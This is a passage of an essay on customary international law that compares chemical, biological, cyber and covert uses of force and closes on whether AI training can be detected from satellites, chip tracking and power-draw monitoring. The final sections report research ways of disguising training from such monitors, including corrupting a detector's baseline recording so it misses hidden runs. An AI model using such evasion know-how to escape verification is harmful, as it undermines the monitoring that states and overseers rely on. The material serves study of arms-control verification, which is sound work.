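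Governments can build a customary rule against torture through legislation, court judgments and condemnations without anyone observing what happens in police cells. Some of these acts have legal effects as well as stating a position. A criminal law against torture gives prosecutors the power to bring charges and victims a legal claim, even where officials rarely enforce it.

A lawyer who counts the same declaration as both practice and legal belief may find a rule that nobody follows. The commentary calls a legal belief without supporting practice "mere aspiration". It also says that a state's practice may carry less weight if its organs behave inconsistently, as when parliament outlaws torture and the police use it. Some human rights lawyers avoid the problem by basing the torture ban on general principles of law, which the Court's Statute lists as a source separate from custom. Others reply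 that a secret violation followed by a public denial is a breach of the rule and does not count as practice against it.

The torture judgment also does not address Baxter's problem of telling custom from treaty compliance. The Convention against Torture, which already had 150 parties in 2012, requires them to make torture a crime. The International Court of Justice counted national laws against torture without asking, as a strict court would have, how many merely carried out that duty.

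A campaigner could apply the same relaxed method to chemical stockpiles, since many states have made the treaty ban on possession part of their criminal law. But stockpiling has not attracted the long series of condemnations that torture has, and those condemnations supported a rule even though torture is carried out in secret.

### Cyber operations

Governments have accepted for more than a decade that international law applies to what states do with computers. According to *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), a UN expert group first said so explicitly in 2013, 14 years after the subject reached the General Assembly's agenda. Later talks on how the law applies ended without consensus in 2017.

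Outside experts tried to answer the question first. The *Tallinn Manual*, which a group of lawyers wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, restated existing law as rules for cyber warfare in 2013. A second edition in 2017 extended the rules to peacetime. The lawyers disagreed about important cases, including whether Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and became public in 2010, was serious enough to give Iran a right of self-defence. No government has officially admitted launching Stuxnet.

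In 2018 legal scholars examined how states had behaved in 11 cyber operations since the *Manual*'s first edition, to see whether the governments involved treated its rules as law. The answer was unclear, and some governments were more interested than others in making the law more certain. The scholars thought that a growing need for joint responses to attacks might eventually lead states to favour the rules more. Their sample could include only operations that had become public, so it probably understates how often governments say nothing.

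One of the cases was a campaign that flooded the websites of American banks with traffic in 2012 and 2013. American officials blamed Iran and asked other countries to help block the traffic. In 2016 US prosecutors charged seven Iranians over the campaign and said they had worked on behalf of the Revolutionary Guard. One of them was also charged with breaking into the control system of a small dam in New York State. The officials who announced the charges described crime and sabotage but did not allege a breach of international law. The United States identified those it held responsible and protested, but its response provides little evidence of a customary rule.

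Part of the reason may be that the United States kept its own thresholds secret. Admiral Michael Rogers, then the nominee to lead US Cyber Command, told the Senate in 2014 that the criteria for assessing events in cyberspace were classified. He expected other countries to define a use of force in their own ways. A government that wants to keep its options open has reason not to accuse others under a rule that would also bind it.

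Since 2018 governments have more often named the states they hold responsible for cyber operations, though not always in legal terms. In February 2018 Britain, the United States and several allies blamed Russia's military for NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine and cost companies around the world billions of dollars. That October Britain accused Russian military intelligence of a series of operations "in flagrant violation of international law" but did not say which rule they had broken. After a cyberattack disabled Albanian government services in 2022, Albania broke off relations with Iran, while the White House said that Iran had disregarded "norms of responsible peacetime State behavior". At the UN those norms are voluntary and states discuss them separately from international law, so a government can condemn an operation without taking a position on whether it was illegal.

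Much more evidence now comes from national positions, papers in which governments explain how they think the law applies. EU Cyber Direct dates the African Union's common position to January 2024, and the EU adopted a declaration that November. Before the UN working group on cyber security finished in July 2025, its chair counted 32 national positions and two regional ones, according to Digital Watch. By July 2026, more than 100 states had published positions individually or collectively, the EU (2026) told the working group's permanent successor. The second figure is much larger because it includes every state that the two regional texts cover.

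The NATO countries are the best documented. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* reports a survey by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu, lawyers who worked at the cyber defence centre. By early 2026, 17 of the 32 allies had published national positions on the law of cyber operations, and ten more were covered only by the EU declaration. Because cyber operations are often covert or deniable, these documents are in many cases the only public evidence of how a state understands the law.

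The allies agree that a cyber operation counts as a use of force if its consequences are comparable to those of a conventional one. They also largely agree that tampering with another country's elections can be unlawful intervention. They disagree about much of the law on operations below those thresholds. Most treat sovereignty as a rule that a harmful intrusion can break, but Britain, with some American support, treats it only as a principle that guides other rules. Most also accept that states have a binding duty to stop others from launching cyber operations from their territory, which Britain and the United States doubt.

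Disagreements are wider outside NATO. Gronke and Steinbrecher describe one group at the UN, including the EU, Japan and Australia, that considers existing law sufficient and another, including Russia, China, Iran and Cuba, that wants a new binding instrument. Some governments, including Russia, Cuba and Nicaragua, have been cautious even about applying the law of armed conflict to cyber operations.

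Cyber operations are the best evidence that hidden use slows the formation of customary law. Until governments began to publish their legal positions on these operations, little practice was known, and governments had given even less legal explanation of it. Secrecy is only part of the reason, because governments avoided accusing attackers of breaking the law even after identifying them. The published positions could eventually help establish customary rules for cyber operations, as declarations did for torture, but governments currently disagree about the rules that matter most for everyday intrusions.

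### Covert force

A government can also use armed force that everyone knows about but no one officially explains. The book containing the chapter *Customary International Law and the Requirement of Publicity* covers quasi-covert and unacknowledged operations in separate chapters.

Two Israeli air strikes show the difference between an open legal claim and an unexplained act. In the first, in June 1981, Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in Iraq, announced the strike and claimed self-defence against a future nuclear attack. The Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Israel's claim and the response are both on record, and most lawyers treat the exchange as evidence against a right to strike so early.

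In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria that the International Atomic Energy Agency later judged very likely to have been a nuclear reactor. Israel did not officially confirm the attack until 2018. Syria complained that Israel had entered its airspace but denied building a reactor. Very few governments protested. The silence of the others is poor evidence of what states think the law allows, because Israel had claimed no legal right that they could accept or reject, and both countries had obscured what had happened. Some commentators nonetheless take the silence as approval of such strikes.

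Public protests can also mislead. The United States began drone strikes in Pakistan in 2004 and did not officially acknowledge them for years. Pakistan's government publicly objected, but a leaked American cable from 2008 recorded its prime minister saying that he would protest in the National Assembly and then ignore the strikes. Other states could not see at the time that the protest was partly for show.

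Secrecy tends to protect a rule that already exists. A state that hides its sarin or won't admit an attack claims no new right, so it does little to change the law. Where no clear rule exists yet, secrecy leaves governments without the claims and responses from which one could develop.

### Why torture and germ warfare differ from hacking

The rows below compare the hidden conduct with stockpiles of chemical weapons before the Chemical Weapons Convention, which some governments kept openly.

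| Conduct | How outsiders usually learn of it | Earlier text specifically against it | Does a government openly claim it is lawful? | Customary ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using biological weapons | Outbreaks, captured records, defectors | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | No | Generally accepted |
| Torture | Survivors, doctors, leaked files | Universal Declaration, 1948, and later treaties | No | Generally accepted |
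| Cyber intrusions below the level of force | Technical investigation, sometimes public accusation | None | Some deny that intrusion alone breaks a rule | Disputed |
| Keeping chemical weapons before 1993 | Public budgets, spying, boasts | None | In effect, yes | None |

An earlier treaty helps customary law form against hidden conduct because it gives accusers a rule to quote. Someone who accuses a state of germ warfare can quote the Geneva Protocol, and the state must then deny the facts or explain why the treaty does not apply. Cyber operations have no equivalent treaty, so it is harder to say exactly what a government has done wrong. But an earlier treaty is not enough by itself, since on the usual view even the near-universal Chemical Weapons Convention has not made its ban on possession customary.

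Unanimity among states seems to be a more direct cause of a customary ban than the visibility of the conduct. Governments that torture almost always deny it or say that their methods fall short of torture, as the United States did after 2001 about the CIA's interrogations. No government has argued that states may use plague as a weapon. Almost every government accepts that international law applies to cyber operations, but this doesn't settle whether a particular intrusion is illegal. Under the United Nations commentary, a customary rule needs broad acceptance with little or no objection, and the ban on torture meets that standard much more easily than any proposed rule on intrusions.

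The interests of powerful states explain much of the unanimity. Intelligence services everywhere break into foreign networks to spy, and they can often use the same access for sabotage. A broad ban on intrusion would outlaw work that the major powers consider essential and are prepared to defend, at least in general terms. A private wish to keep a weapon does not have the same effect. The Soviet Union ran a secret germ weapons programme in breach of a treaty it had helped to write, but it kept endorsing the ban in public, and the programme did not weaken the rule.

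If public claims matter more than private intentions, the ban on possessing biological weapons should be closer to custom than the ban on possessing chemical ones. The United States and the Soviet Union openly kept chemical arsenals into the 1990s. Since the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, no government, including those that never joined it, appears to have claimed a right to keep biological weapons. This difference makes Boothby's view that the ban on possessing biological weapons has already become custom easier to understand, even though their possession is among the hardest to detect.

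## What else could explain the difference between use and possession?

There are at least five explanations besides visibility. Custom might allow possession because states are free to arm unless they agree otherwise, or because governments wanted to be able to retaliate. It might ban use because use hurts people, or because a ban on use can be stated in one sentence. Governments might also have avoided banning chemicals that their own industries needed. These explanations are compatible with one another, but a good one should account for cases that visibility explains poorly, such as chemical arsenals that everyone knew about and torture that hardly anyone outside the prison sees.

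### States are free to arm

The International Court of Justice stated the freedom of states to arm themselves most plainly in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), its judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua. The United States considered Nicaragua's military build-up excessive and took it as proof of aggressive intent. The Court refused to assess the build-up, saying that international law does not limit the level of any sovereign state's armaments except through rules the state has accepted "by treaty or otherwise".

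On this view, a chemical stockpile outside the treaties is lawful for the same reason as a large tank force. The passage correctly implies that states outside the treaties have no duty to give up chemical weapons, nuclear weapons or mines. Read strictly, it would also rule out a customary ban on possession even if almost every state wanted one, because custom normally binds a state without its individual consent. One paragraph is weak support for so broad a rule, because the Court was dismissing an argument about ordinary military forces, it cited no state practice on the point, and the United States had stopped taking part in the case.

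A more serious problem is that states also began with a freedom to use weapons. Greenwood finds in *The Law of Weaponry at the Start of the New Millennium* that states in practice treat a weapon as lawful to use until a rule forbids it. States were once free both to use gas weapons and to store them, and custom took away only the freedom to use them. The Nicaragua passage describes the remaining freedom but does not explain why custom left it in place.

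Greenwood's account of the law's aims suggests a reason for the difference. The law of armed conflict is based on the assumption that states will fight and may defend themselves, and it is meant to limit the resulting suffering. Disarmament is meant to make war less likely by reducing arsenals, whether or not the weapons are especially cruel. Customary law already had general principles about use, including the ban on causing unnecessary suffering, which goes back to an 1868 declaration against small explosive bullets. Many bans on using particular weapons extend one of these principles, but a ban on possession had no comparable customary principle to build on.

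Governments limited possession after the First World War, but only for the defeated states. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to make, import or possess chemical weapons, while the victors kept theirs. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) reports that states that wanted Germany to join the League of Nations as an equal asked whether the ban also affected their own duties. The treaty presented German disarmament as a step towards general arms limitation, but no general ban on possessing chemical weapons followed until 1993.

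The general principles do not explain why gas in particular became illegal to use. Greenwood finds it difficult to name any weapon introduced in the twentieth century that states generally agree violates the principle of unnecessary suffering. The same principles apply to nuclear weapons, but no specific customary ban on their use has developed.

### Retaliation required a stockpile

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 was a contract in which the parties agreed to be bound "as between themselves". Zanders explains that if one side in a war broke the Protocol, the other could reply with the same kind of weapon. The Red Cross study counts 37 states that made this right explicit by entering reservations. In a typical reservation, the state accepted the Protocol only towards other parties and would cease to be bound towards any state whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke the rules.

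Britain, France and the Soviet Union entered reservations to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, but Germany, Switzerland and Mexico did not. When the United States joined in 1975, it reserved the right to retaliate with gas but not with biological weapons.

A government that plans to answer a gas attack with gas needs its own supply, so it could accept a ban on starting chemical warfare and still have a strong reason to resist a ban on stockpiles. Turkey's delegate argued in 1925 that if some states prepared for gas warfare in peacetime, others would have to import the means, and that the victim of a gas attack should be free to reply in kind. According to Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015), the share of independent states with an active offensive chemical programme was never higher than on the eve of the Second World War. Most of the major powers had joined the Protocol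 by then, so possession had spread while the treaty ban on use was in force.

States later gave up retaliation and stockpiles in the same treaties. Parties to the biological and chemical conventions promise "never under any circumstances" to do what the treaties forbid, and the Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow reservations. Most governments then withdrew their reservations to the Protocol to avoid contradicting the conventions. Britain gave up its right to retaliate with germs in 1991 and with gas in 2002, and France withdrew its reservation in 1996.

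NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, an archived guide to the treaty, still lists 23 states with reservations, including China, India, Iraq, Syria and the United States. The Red Cross study counted 20 in 2005, possibly because some reservations, like the American one, cover only gas. Of the 23, only Israel and North Korea are outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. The other 21 have promised never to use chemical weapons, so their right to retaliate with gas has no practical effect while they remain parties.

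The UN General Assembly's *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2024) calls on states that still have reservations to the Protocol to withdraw them. The Assembly adopted it by 181 votes to none, with two abstentions. According to the United Nations, only Israel and the United States abstained in the earlier committee vote.

Retaliation explains the Cold War arsenals better than visibility does. Governments that wanted to deter an attack had reason both to keep gas and to let others know they had it. But this explanation has become much weaker since 1993, because few governments still claim a right to retaliate with gas. Unless those few have great weight in determining custom, it can't explain why most lawyers still find no customary ban on possession.

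The wish to retaliate also weakened the ban on use, but that ban still became custom, perhaps at first only as a ban on first use. A state can also deter a gas attack without having gas. Greenwood notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention leaves its parties free to retaliate by other means, and he thinks the 1996 nuclear opinion left open whether a nuclear response could be lawful. Having other ways to retaliate may have made it easier for well-armed states to give up their chemical stocks.

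### Use injures people, and possession usually does not

Governments may make legal accusations mainly in response to injury. If so, they will accuse a state that attacks with gas, because the attack leaves victims, but tolerate a state that stores nerve agent in a sealed bunker, even when they know where the bunker is.

The law of state responsibility makes a similar distinction. Under the articles that the International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state can complain as the injured party if the offender owed the duty to it individually, or if the breach of a wider duty specially affects it. A state whose town has been shelled with sarin easily qualifies, but it would have a much weaker case if its neighbour had only stockpiled sarin.

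But this legal version of the explanation is partly circular. A government can complain only about the breach of a duty, so it can't bring a claim over a stockpile unless a rule already forbids it. If custom did impose a duty not to keep stockpiles, owed to the international community as a whole, the same articles would let any state complain, injured or not. Harm therefore better explains why governments demand a rule than who may enforce it.

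The earliest League of Nations discussions of gas support the same explanation. In 1920 Britain raised the subject with a commission of military officers. Zanders reports that they considered gas cruel, but no more so than other common methods if armies used it only against combatants. They called its use against anyone else "barbarous and inexcusable". They also said that limiting production in peacetime would not restrict use in war, and that banning laboratory research was out of the question. They condemned gas because of whom it hurt and treated its manufacture as a separate, practical matter.

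Torture fits this explanation well, as long as the injury doesn't have to be to another state. In the Habré case, the International Court of Justice held that any party to the Convention against Torture could demand that Senegal comply with it, even if that party had no special interest. Governments could denounce people's suffering even where no other state was a victim.

Harm is hard to separate from visibility, because outsiders often learn of an attack from the wounded. But custom did not ban the known chemical arsenals, which were visible and injured nobody, and it did ban torture, which was hidden and injured people. Both cases favour harm over visibility, though each has another possible explanation, since governments also wanted the arsenals for deterrence and nobody defended torture as lawful.

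Harm is not enough to produce a ban when powerful states want to keep the weapon. Mines and cyber operations such as NotPetya have caused harm, but neither has led to a customary ban. Possession can also do harm, as the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk showed, and a neighbour's arsenal can force a state to spend heavily on defence. Governments have generally treated these harms as reasons to negotiate, not as legal injuries.

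### A ban on use fits in one sentence

The International Court of Justice considered what kind of treaty rule can become custom in its 1969 North Sea continental shelf judgment. Before looking at what states had done, it asked whether the rule for dividing the seabed had a "fundamentally norm-creating character", meaning that it could form the basis of a general rule of law. The Court doubted it for three reasons:

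- The rule applied only if the neighbouring states failed to agree on a boundary, so it was a fallback.
- It had an exception for "special circumstances", whose meaning and scope were in dispute.
- The treaty allowed states to opt out of the rule by reservation.

A soldier can understand the ban on using gas without a lawyer's help, but the 1925 version does not meet the Court's standards especially well. It was a main duty rather than a fallback, but states disagreed for decades over whether it covered tear gas and civil wars, and dozens entered reservations.

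The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on possession is also a main duty. Its limits depend on a detailed definition, but states have agreed on that definition, and the treaty forbids reservations. If only the Court's three reasons mattered, a bare duty not to keep chemical weapons would be at least as good a candidate for custom as the ban on using them.

The rest of the Convention is much harder to turn into custom. Parties had to declare their stocks and destroy them within ten years of the treaty's entry into force, with a possible extension of up to five, and they must admit OPCW inspectors. Arms Control Law's *What is a chemical weapon?* (2018) describes how a party asked to clarify a suspicion has ten days to answer. Any party can also request a short-notice inspection of any site in another party's territory. The host may keep inspectors out of parts of the site but can't refuse the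 visit. As of March 2018, no party had requested such an inspection.

State practice can't fix a deadline for destroying weapons or set up inspections. This limit explains why a working system of disarmament needs a treaty, but not why custom lacks a simple duty not to have chemical weapons.

Biological weapons are the best test of this explanation. Their convention bans possession in a short article and has no inspectors, so its form should not have been much of an obstacle to the ban becoming custom, yet only a minority of lawyers seem to think it has. A short rule is also not enough by itself, since states could write a ban on using nuclear weapons or mines in one sentence, but neither ban is part of custom.

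### The same chemicals serve industry

The Geneva conference of 1925 met to regulate the arms trade, and Arms Control Law describes how it came to outlaw gas warfare. Theodore Burton, an American senator, proposed a ban on exporting poison gases meant for war. A military committee consulted chemists, physiologists and bacteriologists, who reported that peacetime industry used all the necessary materials every day. One of them, a professor at Columbia University, warned that factories could switch to war production almost overnight, which created "fear and distrust towards a chemically powerful neighbour".

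The committee unanimously rejected the export ban. Nobody could have enforced it in most cases, and it would not have affected countries with large chemical industries. The committee's rapporteur added that the ban would endanger countries without such industries, which could no longer buy what their neighbours could make. He reported that the real solution was for all nations to treat chemical warfare itself as illegal. The conference adopted the Geneva Protocol soon afterwards.

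This is the best direct evidence for any of the rival explanations, because the delegates gave their reasons at the time. They were choosing between a ban on use and a ban on trade, but their main reason applies to stockpiles too. France's delegate had already said in 1920 that preventing the use of gas would require preventing its manufacture, and that this would be even harder than preventing the manufacture of guns and ammunition.

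The Chemical Weapons Convention got round the problem by banning purposes instead of substances. Under what lawyers call the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. The Convention permits four kinds of purpose:

- peaceful activities such as industry, farming, research and medicine;
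- protection against toxic chemicals;
- military activities that do not rely on a chemical's toxicity;
- law enforcement, including riot control.

At a waterworks serving a large city, 100 tonnes of chlorine is a lawful supply of disinfectant. At an artillery depot with empty shells and filling equipment, the same chlorine would be a chemical weapon. At a small town's waterworks, the quantity alone would be suspicious. The criterion also covers poisons that the Convention doesn't list. Arms Control Law notes that the Novichok nerve agents, one of which poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury in 2018, were not listed at the time.

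The criterion makes the ban hard to evade on paper but makes possession harder for other states to judge. A neighbour that photographs the chlorine tanks still doesn't know what the chlorine is for. An attack mostly removes this doubt, because releasing chlorine over enemy trenches shows what the army intended it for. States can therefore agree more easily on whether someone has used a chemical weapon than on whether someone has one, even if they can see the chemicals in both cases.

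In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) tested how civilian uses of weapons technologies affect arms control. They examined 24 technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. For each case, they rated how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors need to look. They also rated how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might learn.

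| Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Use is narrow | Use is widespread |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 cases, including long-range missiles from the 1970s; best prospects for agreement | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft; agreements with few or limited inspections |
| No | 6 cases, including chemical and nuclear technology; agreements that cover less or inspect more | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and modern biotechnology; almost no agreements |

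Long-range missiles show that a state can see a weapon without recognising it. By 1962 American satellites had found the main launch sites of the Soviet space programme. But the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for its missiles, so the United States demanded inspections, and talks on a freeze failed. By the early 1970s military missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch sites. The United States dropped its demand for inspections. Coe and Vaynman had credited satellites for the agreements that followed, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the change in the rockets mattered independently of better satellites.

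They interpret the Geneva Protocol similarly. Governments could not separate chemical weapons from chemical industry, so they restricted only "the most observable battlefield use". The 1993 Convention added inspections, and chemical companies pressed to limit them to protect their trade secrets. On this account, dual use supports the observability argument more than it competes with it, because it explains why outsiders can't recognise a stockpile.

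Vaynman and Volpe's study is limited evidence here because it covers negotiated agreements, not custom. They set out to isolate the effect of technology, so they do not measure how much politics matters by comparison. Their ratings are judgements, with only two levels for each feature. The Biological Weapons Convention fits their theory awkwardly because it belongs to the group with the worst prospects for agreement, though they regard its weak verification as support for the theory.

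### How the explanations fit the cases

In the table's rows for the four kinds of weapon, "use" means that the explanation shows why custom does or does not ban use, and "possession" means the same for possession. Cyber operations and torture have no clear equivalent of a stockpile, so their rows show only whether each explanation fits.

| Case | Observability | Freedom to arm | Retaliation | Harm | Form of the rule | Dual use |
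|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons: custom bans use only | Use; perhaps possession since 1993 | Possession | Possession, until 1993 | Both | Use; possession in part | Possession |
| Biological weapons: custom bans use only, on the usual view | Possession | Possession | Possession, until the 1970s | Both | Use | Possession |
| Nuclear weapons: no specific ban | Neither | Possession | Both | Possession | Possession | Neither |
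| Anti-personnel mines: limits on use, no ban | Possession | Possession | Both, loosely | Possession | Possession | Neither |
| Cyber operations: states dispute the rules | Fits | Not relevant | Fits in part | Fits in part | Fits | Fits |
| Torture: custom bans it | Does not fit | Not relevant | Not relevant | Fits | Fits in part | Not relevant |
| Would it hold if every stockpile were visible? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | In part |

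The entries are judgements, and some are debatable. Retaliation applies only loosely to mines, because a minefield discourages invasion by blocking the ground rather than by threatening to strike back. The form of the rule only partly fits torture, because the ban is short but governments argue about which methods it covers.

Suppose satellites could identify the contents of every drum in every bunker. Governments would still be free to arm and would still want to deter their enemies, and possession would still have no victims. Inspectors would have less to do, but states would still need a treaty to set deadlines for destruction. States would know exactly which dual-use chemicals a neighbour had, but they would still have to guess why it had them.

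Of the six explanations, only observability predicts that full transparency would remove the main obstacle to a customary ban on possession. The Cold War arsenals are evidence against that prediction, because they were known and nobody called them illegal. Retaliation and harm both explain why nobody did, and the harm explanation still applies now that few governments claim a right to retaliate with gas.

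## Is harmful use of AI easier to see than its development?

The observability argument works only if harmful use is easier to see than possession. For gas it usually is, because an attack leaves casualties and residues, while a store of nerve agent looks like any other warehouse. For AI, the reverse is partly true. The largest training sites are among the most conspicuous industrial buildings of the decade, while a missile strike looks the same whether an officer or a program picked the target.

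"Development" and "use" are too broad to settle the question. A developer first trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, on thousands of specialised chips. It then holds the finished model, tests it, puts it to work internally and perhaps releases it. A state, a criminal or the developer itself may then do harm with it. At each stage, customary law depends on whether outsiders can notice an event and tell who is responsible, and whether an injured state would find out.

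### The largest training sites are in plain view

Thousands of chips running together for weeks give off a great deal of heat, which the building has to remove. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses the cooling equipment to find and measure data centres from outside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling units with rows of fans, a line of backup generators, and a substation. Researchers usually start from a news story or company announcement, look for the site in satellite images, and search local permit files. They then count the fans to estimate how much power the computers can draw. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

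In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with a capacity of about 1,037 MW. xAI's Colossus 2, which had led the September ranking, was second with about 946 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

The method also works in countries that publish few permits. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia can draw 170 MW, based on satellite images, company disclosures and the supply of Chinese chips.

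About one in five of these estimates is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. The database covers roughly 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

A more serious limit for the law is that the ranking shows how much power a site can draw but not what it computes. A 1,000 MW site might be training one enormous model or many small ones, or answering customers' questions. Epoch AI often can't even find out which company is renting the chips. Outsiders are much like a neighbour who has photographed the chlorine tanks at a waterworks but doesn't know what the chlorine is for.

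### Smaller sites are much harder to find

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how quickly computing sites become harder to see as they get smaller. They measure sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 uses the same kind of cooling units as hospitals and hotels. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

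How much this matters depends on what a treaty would forbid. Several proposals would cap the total number of calculations that go into training a model. Koopmanschap and Barten list four with a definite ceiling, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. The time a site needs to reach a ceiling is

time = ceiling ÷ (number of chips × calculations per second per chip × share achieved in practice)

The table uses Epoch AI's peak figure for an H100, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and an assumed training speed of a third of that.

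| Site, in H100-equivalents | What outsiders can see | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A container with ordinary air conditioning | 175 days | 4.8 years | 480 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like a hospital's | 18 days | 175 days | 48 years |
| 10,000 | Distinctive cooling plant, about 10 MW | 42 hours | 18 days | 4.8 years |
| 100,000 | A very large industrial site | 4 hours | 42 hours | 175 days |

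To exceed the highest ceiling within half a year, a government would need about 100,000 chips in one place or well connected, which would be hard to hide. A single container of chips would be enough to exceed the lowest ceiling in the same time. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips in about two months. At about a kilowatt per chip, the site would draw about 2 MW.

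The 10 MW boundary is uncertain because it rests on one open-source classifier of satellite images, which detected every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. Deliberate concealment makes larger sites harder to detect, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Because buildings are hard to find, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking the chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory they need, so monitors could count chips as they leave a handful of factories. Chips already sold are harder to track. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI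 chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest but still leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several distant sites, each of which could be too small to attract attention.

### What are the chips doing?

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors would have to check that a country has described its declared AI work accurately and that it has no undeclared AI work at known or hidden sites. They consider agreements covering thousands of chips over several months and identify six largely independent ways of checking: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

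In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that inspectors would struggle to classify a chip's work from its power consumption if a determined state tried to mislead them. Three studies published between September and November 2026 had better results, although two measured a single chip and the third used simulated data.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces of the current while the chip trained models, ran them, did unrelated computing or sat idle. A classifier distinguished training from the other kinds of work with 97% accuracy, even for models that weren't in its training data. Training is recognisable mainly by the dips in power when the chip periodically pauses its heavy calculation to update the weights.

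The researchers then tried to disguise training in four ways. The most successful was to update only a small set of added parameters and mix those updates with stretches of ordinary use. A classifier trained on the other three disguises but not this one detected it between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the short dip in power raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%.

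An inspector is more likely to have a meter on a building's main supply than a sensor on every chip, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated the power draw of a whole data centre in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, which makes the building's power draw rise and fall in a rhythm. The rhythm drifts as individual chips slow down, and they tracked it with a method physicists use to search for gravitational waves. They detected at least 96% of the training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

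The most effective way to hide training was to drastically vary the amount of work in each cycle. This concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs, with false alarms on 0.1% of days. In small-scale tests, it also took 93% to 267% more computing power to train a model equally well this way. These results come from a model of a data centre, and the researchers chose the features of ordinary use that the detector had to distinguish from training. The meter responds to a regular rhythm, so other work with a similar cycle would also set it off.

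In the third study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the permitted work on one H200 GPU and flagged anything that looked different, so the detector needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, usually within about three seconds.

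The monitor's weak point is the original recording, which sets its alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the recording's 340 windows, the monitor detected none of one kind of hidden training. It showed no sign of a fault. Testing it with undisguised training didn't reveal the problem, because it still caught that kind.

Even a low false-alarm rate becomes a problem at scale. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, a site with 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 1,100 an hour. That rate is very rough because it is based on a single alarm. Inspectors would combine signals across chips, but nobody has yet shown how well this works in a full data centre. The facility meter would produce far fewer false alarms, about one a day if inspectors watched 1,000 sites. A government would still need to know which alarms were real before publicly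 accusing another.

The other methods are mostly at an earlier stage.

| Method | What it could show | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which code and model a chip ran, or roughly where it is | Whether they would withstand a state that has the chip in its hands; *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds a substantial gap |
| Network taps | Whether the traffic between chips matches the declared work | Suitable devices and analysis; *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* offers a schematic design |
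| Re-running part of the declared work | Whether a declared training run really produced the declared model | Needs computers that both sides trust, and defences against faked code and data |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | That the chips can serve users but not train a large model together | Probably possible with small changes to existing technology, but needs physical access |
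| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation that staff know about | Available now, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares ways of enforcing rules through chips, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the methods that rely on chips and sensors until much more research is done.

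All these methods except whistleblowing and intelligence need the inspected state's cooperation, so they face Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article on new technology in arms control, adds that closer monitoring is easier to accept if the inspected country can confirm what a sensor can collect. Counting data centres by satellite avoids the trade-off, but if a probe is placed inside one, the inspected state has to be able to confirm what it can collect.

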